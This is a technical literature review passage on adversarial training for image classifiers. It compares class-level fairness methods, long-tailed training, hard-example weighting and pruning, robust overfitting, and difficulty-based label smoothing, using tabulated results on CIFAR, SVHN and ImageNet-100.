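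*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced balance adversarial training (BAT), which adjusts the attack strength for each class so that attacked images end up close to the decision boundary. Each class then provides examples of similar difficulty, some barely classified correctly and some barely misclassified. BAT is also designed to stop attacks from pushing images into some wrong classes much more often than others.

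CFA, the class-wise calibrated method, adjusts each class's perturbation budget and regularisation strength. According to Zhang and colleagues, who compared it with their own fairness method, it bases these settings on the previous epoch's performance. It also averages the network's parameters over time, but only when the model does well enough on held-out images.

| Method | What it adjusts for each class | What determines the setting |
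|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced reweighting | Loss weight | Number of training images |
| FRL | Loss weight, perturbation budget or both | How far the class's errors exceed the average |
| BAT | Attack strength | Distance to the decision boundary |
| CFA | Perturbation budget and regularisation | Performance in the previous epoch |

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) argues that most methods of this kind set class weights by heuristics and so can't guarantee a thorough search for the best weights.

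### Differences within a class

Lin and colleagues raise a different objection to class reweighting in support of HAM. If FRL doubles the weight of the class "cat", it doubles the loss on every cat image, including those the model still classifies correctly under attack. These easy images add nothing to the class's error rate, and their gradients may conflict with those of the hard images. Dropping the easy images can resolve that conflict, which a class weight can't do.

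This argument is plausible but incomplete. Easy cat images still contribute to the training loss, and they may stay easy partly because the network keeps training on them. Lin and colleagues also didn't measure gradient conflict within classes, though their argument depends on such conflict. HAM beat FRL, BAT and CFA on the worst class, but only under PGD.

The opposite objection is that instance weights don't guarantee good performance on any class. HAM gives cat images more weight only because more of them fail its three-step test. If many images of a weak class passed that test but failed the full attack, HAM would reduce that class's influence on training when it should increase it. On CIFAR-100, HAM even widened the gap between classes. FRL does include class errors in its objective, but meeting its limits on those errors in training doesn't guarantee meeting them on test images.

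Mou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, also work with individual images, but they alter the hard ones instead of reweighting them. Their method, FairAT, does this in each epoch:

1. Run the previous epoch's model on the original training images and rank them by cross-entropy loss.
2. Treat a fixed share with the highest losses as hard.
3. Apply Cutout, which masks part of a picture, to the hard images.
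4. Run adversarial training on these together with the unaltered easy images.

A larger weight increases the same picture's influence on training, whereas Cutout can give the network a different version of the picture each time. The table shows robust errors on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. FairAT builds on TRADES, so TRADES is the most appropriate baseline for it.

| Method | Average, PGD | Worst class, PGD | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
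|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.00% | 83.80% | 58.67% | 85.50% |
| Simple class reweighting | 57.44% | 82.90% | 59.30% | 85.00% |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 54.13% | 70.10% | 56.74% | 74.60% |
| TRADES | 48.64% | 77.50% | 52.27% | 82.70% |
| FairAT | 47.66% | 66.00% | 51.33% | 73.30% |

Under AutoAttack, FairAT lowers the worst-class error of TRADES by 9.4 points and its average error by 0.9. Its lead over FRL on the worst class shrinks from 4.1 points under PGD to 1.3 under AutoAttack, although its average error is still much lower. The choice of hardness measure made little difference, as the worst-class error under PGD stayed between 66% and 67% for all four that Mou and colleagues tried.

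Their results also show that PGD can overstate the robustness of class-level methods. On SVHN, FRL's average robust error rose from 44.6% under PGD to 64.2% under AutoAttack, while the error of ordinary adversarial training rose only from 46.5% to 53.3%.

### Long-tailed data

A long-tailed dataset has a few common classes and many rarer ones. Researchers often use a version of CIFAR-10 whose class sizes fall gradually from 5,000 images to 100, for a total of about 14,000.

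Wu and colleagues found that adjusting the logits after ordinary adversarial training worked better on this dataset than class-balanced focal loss. They subtracted the logarithm of each class's image count from its logit, which raises the rarest class's logit by ln 50, or about 3.9, relative to that of the most common class. This requires no extra training.

| Method on long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
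|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.33% | 28.15% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 64.33% | 29.01% |
| Logit correction at test time | 74.25% | 30.45% |
| RoBal | 74.51% | 32.04% |

RoBal, Wu and colleagues' full method, computes logits using only the direction of the feature vectors and sets different margins for common and rare classes. The simple correction achieved more than half of RoBal's gain under AutoAttack. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, RoBal only matched TRADES, at 18.7%.

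*Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) found that PGD overstated RoBal's robustness. Multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack, which had exposed the same problem in GAIRAT, cut RoBal's accuracy from 38.5% to 33.5%.

REAT is designed to balance the attacks as well as the training. With long-tailed data, the model mistakes most attacked images for common classes. REAT counts how many attacked images the model assigned to each class in the previous epoch, turns the counts into effective-number weights, and multiplies the attack's loss by them. It also has a penalty that separates the features of rare classes from the rest.

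The weights as published shouldn't affect the attack, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The measured effect was small. Training with balanced softmax, which builds the logit correction into the training loss, scored 31.15% under AutoAttack. Adding the attack weights raised this to 31.68%, a difference no larger than the uncertainty Li and colleagues report. Adding the feature penalty gave 32.08%. Ordinary adversarial training scored 27.71%, so most of the improvement came from balanced softmax.

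Li and colleagues also trained on small balanced datasets with the same total number of images. When class sizes differed by a factor of up to 100, REAT scored 28.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.2% for the balanced dataset. With a factor of 10, the scores were 39.3% and 41.5%. They conclude that imbalance does more harm than a shortage of data. But the rarest class also has far fewer images in the unbalanced dataset than in the balanced one, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having too little data.

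A more recent method, RobustLT, changes the perturbation budget instead of the loss weight. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give class y this budget:

ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(ln K_y) / (average of √(ln K) over all training images)

K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and α sets how much the budgets differ. With RobustLT's settings of ε = 8/255 and α = 0.3, the most common class in long-tailed CIFAR-10 gets a budget of 5.6/255 and the rarest gets about 12.9/255. The average budget over all images stays at 8/255. RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero during the first 80% of training on this dataset, so the differences between class budgets may not explain all of its gains.

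The table shows robust accuracy before and after adding RobustLT to four methods on long-tailed CIFAR-10. The rare classes are the eight smallest. AT-BSL combines balanced softmax with data augmentation.

| Base method | All classes, AutoAttack, sizes differing up to 50-fold | Rare classes, 20-step PGD, sizes differing up to 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 26.15% → 27.49% | 10.87% → 13.73% |
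| RoBal | 28.92% → 31.03% | 18.45% → 26.89% |
| REAT | 27.11% → 29.98% | 14.31% → 21.17% |
| AT-BSL | 34.57% → 37.49% | 26.39% → 32.28% |

The gains under AutoAttack are smaller but consistent. The paper's averages imply that the two most common classes lost between 1 and 6 points under PGD, much less than the 18 or 19 that common classes lost in Wang and colleagues' test of class weights. The datasets and networks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison.

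Scores from different papers are especially hard to compare here. REAT reached 33.4% under AutoAttack in Li and colleagues' own test but 27.1% in the RobustLT study, even though both used the same architecture and 50-fold imbalance. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues kept the model that was most robust on the test set, which inflates the score.

### Combining class and instance weights

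Class and instance weights can work together because they address different problems. The simplest combination multiplies them. If c is the class weight and v is the instance weight, image i gets:

wᵢ = c(yᵢ) · vᵢ / Σⱼ c(yⱼ) · vⱼ

Weighting hard examples more heavily changes the balance between classes if one class has more hard images. Suppose a batch has four cats with instance weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and four cars with 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Even with equal class weights, the cats get 70% of the total weight. That may be desirable if cats are the weaker class, but not if the class weights were meant to give each class a fixed share.

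The alternative is to rescale the instance weights within each class. Cats and cars then each get 50% of the total weight, and the instance weights only affect how that 50% is split within the class. The one hard car gets 37.5% of the total, while each hard cat gets 16%. This is unstable in small batches, because a batch of 128 has about 13 images per class on balanced CIFAR-10, and HAM might drop all the cars, leaving no car weights to rescale.

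Wang and colleagues tested the first approach in the form of class-balanced focal loss, which multiplies a class weight by the focal factor. They compared it with class weights alone on four unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. Two versions have only two class sizes, and in the other two the sizes fall gradually from class to class. The figures are robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Class sizes | Class weights alone, average | With focal factor, average | Class weights alone, rare classes | With focal factor, rare classes |
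|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes, 10:1 | 41.34% | 41.19% | 42.15% | 41.02% |
| Two sizes, 100:1 | 25.58% | 14.46% | 10.33% | 0.00% |
| Gradual, up to 10:1 | 41.02% | 38.86% | 41.67% | 42.41% |
| Gradual, up to 100:1 | 29.01% | 27.15% | 26.53% | 33.56% |

Adding the focal factor lowered average accuracy in every row, though it helped the rare classes in both gradual datasets. Training seems to have failed in the second row, where even clean accuracy was only 15%. On SVHN, however, the combination raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

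Wu and colleagues tested the same combination under AutoAttack but didn't test the class weights without the focal factor. Neither study combined class weights with attack-step counts or early dropping. A useful test would compare class weights, instance weights and both ways of combining them on the same network, and report AutoAttack accuracy for each class.

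## Does training on hard examples cause overfitting?

Giving hard examples more weight assumes that a network can learn something from them that applies to new images. Several studies of robust overfitting suggest that it often can't, because they found that robust accuracy on test images falls just as the network starts to fit its hardest training images. HAM improved robustness even though it does nearly the opposite of what these studies recommend, keeping the hard images and dropping the easy ones.

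### Training only on the hardest images

Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack throughout training. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on either the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest, or 10,000 random ones. Each subset had 1,000 images per class, so the mix of classes can't explain differences in their results.

With PGD training, training on the easiest images caused no robust overfitting, and training on random ones caused the usual decline. Training on the hardest images didn't produce a working model. Accuracy under attack stayed close to 10%, the level of guessing, and changing the optimiser or its learning rate didn't help.

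Hard images are much less of a problem in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues, who rank images by how often the network misclassifies them during training, compared the two kinds of training directly:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
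| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Their hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes, which may explain some of the gap, but Liu and colleagues' balanced subset failed too.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset, as is normal in practice, and tracked the loss on ten groups of images, from easiest to hardest. The loss fell fastest on the easiest group at first, but late in training it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while the test error rose. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger network. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images didn't change.

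Timing alone doesn't prove causation, so removing images is a better test. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) did this, scoring each image's quality by its behavior during adversarial training. Training on the higher-scoring half of the images produced almost no robust overfitting. Removing images at random usually left the overfitting in place, however many remained, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement.

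### Why harder data hurts a linear model

Liu and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier becomes less robust when its training data is harder. In their model, the centres of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance r, with random noise around them. A small r means that the classes overlap more, which makes the images harder. The test data mixes several groups with different distances rₖ and shares pₖ, but the training set comes from only one group, with distance r. The robust test error is:

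R = Σₖ pₖ · Φ(rₖ · g(r) − ε), where g(r) ≈ √(C₁ − 1/(C₂ · r²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on r or ε. The function g(r) measures how closely the classifier's direction matches the true direction between the class centres. When r is small, noise obscures the true direction, so g(r) is smaller and the error is larger.

Suppose the test images have rₖ = 3 and the attack budget is 1. The robust error is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3g − 1, which is 8% if g is 0.8 and 31% if g is 0.5. Without an attack, the errors would be 1% and 7%, so the attack widens the gap from 6 points to 23.

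The theorem compares training only on hard data with training only on easy data. It doesn't cover adding hard images to easy ones, which is the choice that matters in practice. It also requires far more input dimensions than training examples. For images with 3,072 dimensions, its conditions allow only about 70 training images.

For deep networks, Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how sharply a model's output can change as its input changes. The limit was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. A model whose output changes more sharply is generally easier to attack, although the sharpest change a model actually produces could be far below its estimated limit.

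### Giving hard images less weight

If fitting hard images does harm, one remedy is to reverse GAIRAT's weighting. Liu and colleagues made each image's weight proportional to the probability that the network gives the correct class after the attack. The toy cats show the effect, treating the weights as fixed during each update:

| Cat | Probability of cat, attacked | Share of weight | Share of gradient, equal weights | Share of gradient, new weights |
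|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 0.04 | 1.7% | 34.9% | 4.4% |
| Very near the boundary | 0.35 | 15.8% | 23.5% | 26.5% |
| Beaten by the attack | 0.43 | 18.9% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| Barely safe under attack | 0.55 | 24.4% | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Safe | 0.88 | 39.2% | 4.3% | 12.2% |

The safe cat has the largest weight but not the largest gradient. Cross-entropy's gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p, so weighting it by p gives p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the decision boundary when there are two classes. This rule therefore reduces the influence of the badly misclassified cat and increases that of the cats nearest the boundary after the attack.

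Liu and colleagues tested the rule in a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch and needs only one new attack step. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%, though the baseline came from a public leaderboard, so differences in setup could account for some of the gain. In a separate run, they blended the fixed labels with the network's own past predictions and reached 51.17%, a much larger gain than they got from changing the weights.

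The weighting rule doesn't seem to transfer well to standard adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' code in that setting, the rule lowered robust accuracy from 51.81% to 21.93%. One possible reason is that an image with a low probability gets little weight, so the network learns little from it and its probability stays low. A milder rule, which reduces each image's weight according to its past difficulty, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.20%.

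### Pruning and memorisation

Lee and colleagues also removed images from CIFAR-10 altogether. They trained WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack they used in place of AutoAttack.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

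Removing the hardest images raised robustness by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more than about 20% of the dataset did not improve robustness further. The best cut-off also depended on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, removing even the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%. This is consistent with *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), which found no robust overfitting in TRADES when the budget was small.

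Lee and colleagues trained one model on the full dataset and another without the 5,000 hardest images. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, while the second got them all wrong. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, a model that hadn't trained on them still did well. They concluded that the network memorises the labels of hard images without learning a pattern that carries over to new ones.

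This test is partly circular, because Lee and colleagues chose the hard images for being the ones that networks tend to get wrong. A second test is more convincing. They gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels and measured accuracy at the end of training:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
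| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

The original labels added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, and the network would have been more robust if it had been trained without the images.

### A theory of memorised features

Lee and colleagues' theory describes each ordinary image as having one strong feature that an attack can't reverse and many weak ones that it can. Hard images lack the strong feature. They have a memorisation feature instead, which looks as strong as the robust one during training but is weak in new images. With m ordinary images and n hard ones, adversarial training divides its weight between the two strong features in this ratio:

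robust feature : memorisation feature = m : n

Adding hard images therefore shifts weight towards a feature that fails on new data. The theory predicts that robust accuracy falls on both ordinary and hard images. Clean accuracy falls on ordinary images but rises on hard ones, because even a weak feature is useful when there is no attack.

The result follows largely from the assumption that hard images contain nothing robust to learn. The predicted loss on ordinary images also requires the classifier to have a non-zero bias, a constant that it adds to every score. Without one, reducing the robust feature's weight makes the scores smaller but doesn't change any predictions. The model has two equally common, symmetrical classes, so a bias of zero would be the natural choice.

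The predicted drop in accuracy can also be tiny. If the robust feature still averages 1 after the attack and the bias is 0.5, making a fifth of the training images hard lowers robust accuracy on ordinary images from 81.2% to 81.1%. The theory explains how hard images could do harm, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

### Softer labels for harder images

Pruning requires a cut-off between useful and harmful images, and the best one varies. Lee and colleagues' alternative, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, keeps every image but makes the labels of harder ones less certain. The target probability for the labelled class is:

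t = 1 − (1 − λ) · s

Here s is the image's difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the remaining 1 − t equally. With λ = 0.5, an easy cat image keeps a target of 100% cat, while the hardest gets 50% cat and about 5.6% for each of the other nine classes. If the hardest image is mislabeled and shows a dog, the network no longer has to become nearly certain that it shows a cat.

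Lee and colleagues measured difficulty for 90 epochs and then applied the softer labels, ten epochs before the learning rate dropped. The table compares this method with others on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Adaptive auto attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Removing the 5,000 hardest images | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
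| Equal smoothing for all images | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Less weight for harder images | 86.10% | 57.32% | 53.20% |
| Difficulty-proportional label smoothing | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

The new method raised accuracy under the stronger attack by 2.2 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Smoothing all labels equally, by almost the same average amount, gained only 0.2 points under that attack, so it matters which images get the softer labels. The new method also gained a point under RayS, a separate attack that can expose gradient masking.

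On SVHN, the model scored 76.53% under PGD but 42.01% under adaptive auto attack. This gap looks like a sign of gradient masking, though 42.01% is still well above the baseline's 35.20%.

The hardest images may need softer labels because their original ones are unreliable. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* describes many of them as difficult to recognise and possibly mislabelled. It also compares how two different networks rank 500 images by loss under attack and reports a Kendall correlation of 0.78, so the networks agreed on which image was harder in about 89% of pairs.

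### Choosing easy subsets

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, took pruning further with EasyCore, which keeps the images whose loss is least sensitive, on average over training, to small pixel changes. They ran TRADES on these images and, for comparison, on a random subset of the same size.

| Dataset | Share kept | Random subset, PGD accuracy | EasyCore, PGD accuracy |
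|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 23.83% | 28.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 46.27% | 48.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 14.05% | 19.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 22.40% | 25.53% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5% | 19.16% | 22.36% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20% | 41.78% | 43.66% |
| ImageNet-100 | 40% | 52.76% | 51.66% |

Easy images were clearly the better choice on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-100, they did better than random ones at 5% and 20% of the data but slightly worse at 40%. Ramesh and colleagues don't compare these subsets with the full dataset, so their results are useful to someone who can train on only part of the data, but they don't show that adding the hard images would make the model worse. The researchers also tested the adversarially trained models only with PGD.

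### Does the network learn failed images too well?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes a model's logits. In a model trained on clean images and tested with random noise, the logits changed most on images where the attack succeeded. In an adversarially trained model under PGD, however, they changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training over-learns the images where the attack succeeds, making their logits so stable that these images no longer help to position the decision boundary.

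Low confidence could explain the smaller change on failed images more simply than excessive learning does. An image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. In the toy classifier, the attack lowers every cat's "cat" logit by 0.4 and raises its "dog" logit by 0.4, whether or not the prediction changes. In a deep network, confident images usually have larger logits, which leaves more room for change.

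Wang and Liu's remedy is to penalize logits that change unevenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. Their main version penalizes differences between the change over the first half of the path and the change over the second half. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00% and clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20%. When added to TRADES, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.62% to 47.47%. The penalty applies equally to easy and hard images, so the gains don't confirm that over-learning hard images was the problem.

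### Hard now or hard throughout training?

HAM's supporters blame easy images for overfitting. Lin and colleagues argue that the network becomes overconfident on easy adversarial examples, and that dropping them reduces this problem. Experiments by Yu and colleagues support this view, since robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the low-loss images but not when they removed the high-loss ones. They got the same result with several datasets and architectures, and with a limit on L2 distance as well as on the change per pixel.

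These findings seem to contradict those of Liu and Lee, but the researchers measured difficulty differently. Yu and colleagues sorted images by current loss, while Liu, Lee and their colleagues used each image's record over training. A persistently hard image has a low current loss once the network has memorised it, so it counts as easy by the first measure and hard by the second.

The harmful images in Yu and colleagues' experiments may be ones the network had memorised, since most of them reached a low loss only after the learning rate fell, which is also when Lee and colleagues' network began to memorise hard images. If so, HAM might reduce overfitting by dropping a memorised image once it withstands three attack steps, before the network becomes even more confident about it.

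This explanation is still conjecture, because none of these studies compared both measures on the same images. It also doesn't explain why removing images with a high current loss failed to stop overfitting, even though it should have kept the network from memorising the hardest ones. Perhaps moderately hard images cause most of the overfitting.

Lee and colleagues tested how long difficulty needs to be tracked. Label smoothing reached 53.34% when they measured difficulty over only the first 10 epochs, compared with 54.03% for 90 epochs. Many persistently hard images therefore seem identifiable long before the network memorises them.

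### Near the boundary or mislabelled?

HAM treats an ordinary image of a cat near the decision boundary and an image of a dog mislabelled "cat" as equally hard if both fail its three-step test, but the two may have opposite effects on training. Hua and colleagues' MNIST tests suggest this, because robustness depended on attacking examples near the boundary but not on attacking images that the model misclassified even before the attack. Liu and colleagues' weighting is consistent with this, as it favours images near the boundary over badly misclassified ones.

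The evidence for this distinction is good but incomplete. Hua and colleagues changed which images they attacked without changing the set of training images. None of these studies repeated the pruning experiment after correcting the labels of the hardest CIFAR-10 images. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because removing 10,000 images helped and CIFAR-10 has far fewer labelling errors than that. Most of the removed images must have been correctly labelled but unusual.

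### Dropped for one update or for good?

Robust accuracy fell by 2.1 points when Lee and colleagues permanently removed easy images. This may not count against HAM, which drops an image for only one update at a time and so could preserve most of the benefit of easy images. That explanation is plausible but untested, since a test would need to compare dropping the same images temporarily and permanently.

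Ramesh and colleagues argue that it is better to remove hard images permanently, because choosing a new subset during training lets harmful images return. They compared EasyCore with adversarial coreset selection, an earlier pruning method. When both kept 60% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore reached 48.01%, compared with 45.98% for a version of the earlier method that chose a new subset every 20 epochs.

However, the version that kept choosing new subsets beat the fixed version of the same method in all eight comparisons. At 60% of CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 45.98% and the fixed version scored 44.27%. Choosing new subsets therefore seems to have helped, and EasyCore's advantage probably comes from which images it chooses.

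### Average or worst-class robustness?

Hard images could reduce average robustness but be necessary for robustness on the weakest class. HAM's ablation gives this some support, since dropping hard images improved average robustness more than worst-class robustness. This evidence comes from one study, which used PGD and a baseline that had probably overfitted.

Lee and colleagues found that harder classes can also benefit when the network fits hard images less closely. Their label smoothing raised robust accuracy on the five harder CIFAR-10 classes from 35.98% to 39.44%, and on the five easier ones from 67.62% to 68.66%. They don't report accuracy on the worst class, so their results can't be compared directly with HAM's.

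Pruning may be less fair to the harder classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of images overall raised robust accuracy by 0.56 points, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it by only 0.14 points. The benefit seems to depend on removing more images from the harder classes. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by class after pruning, so those classes may have become less robust even as the average improved.

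### Does the test attack change the answer?

The choice of attack can change whether pruning seems to help. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.3 points under PGD but rose by 0.8 under adaptive auto attack. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, accuracy also rose under one attack and fell under the other, although the improvement on STL-10 was negligible. On SVHN, accuracy rose under both attacks.

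This may explain a disagreement between two groups of researchers who both attribute overfitting to hard images. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and trained on progressively larger subsets. They found that adding the hard images still improved the model if they stopped training early. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images improved even the best model from each run. If Liu and colleagues evaluated their models with PGD, as seems likely, the results are compatible, because the model Lee and colleagues trained without the hard images also did slightly worse under PGD.

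HAM's results all come from PGD attacks, so they could overstate the value of keeping hard images. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the measured effect of pruning differed by only about a point between the two attacks. A difference that small couldn't explain HAM's 21-point improvement on the worst class, but it could easily cancel the 1.4-point gain in average robustness from HAM's weights.
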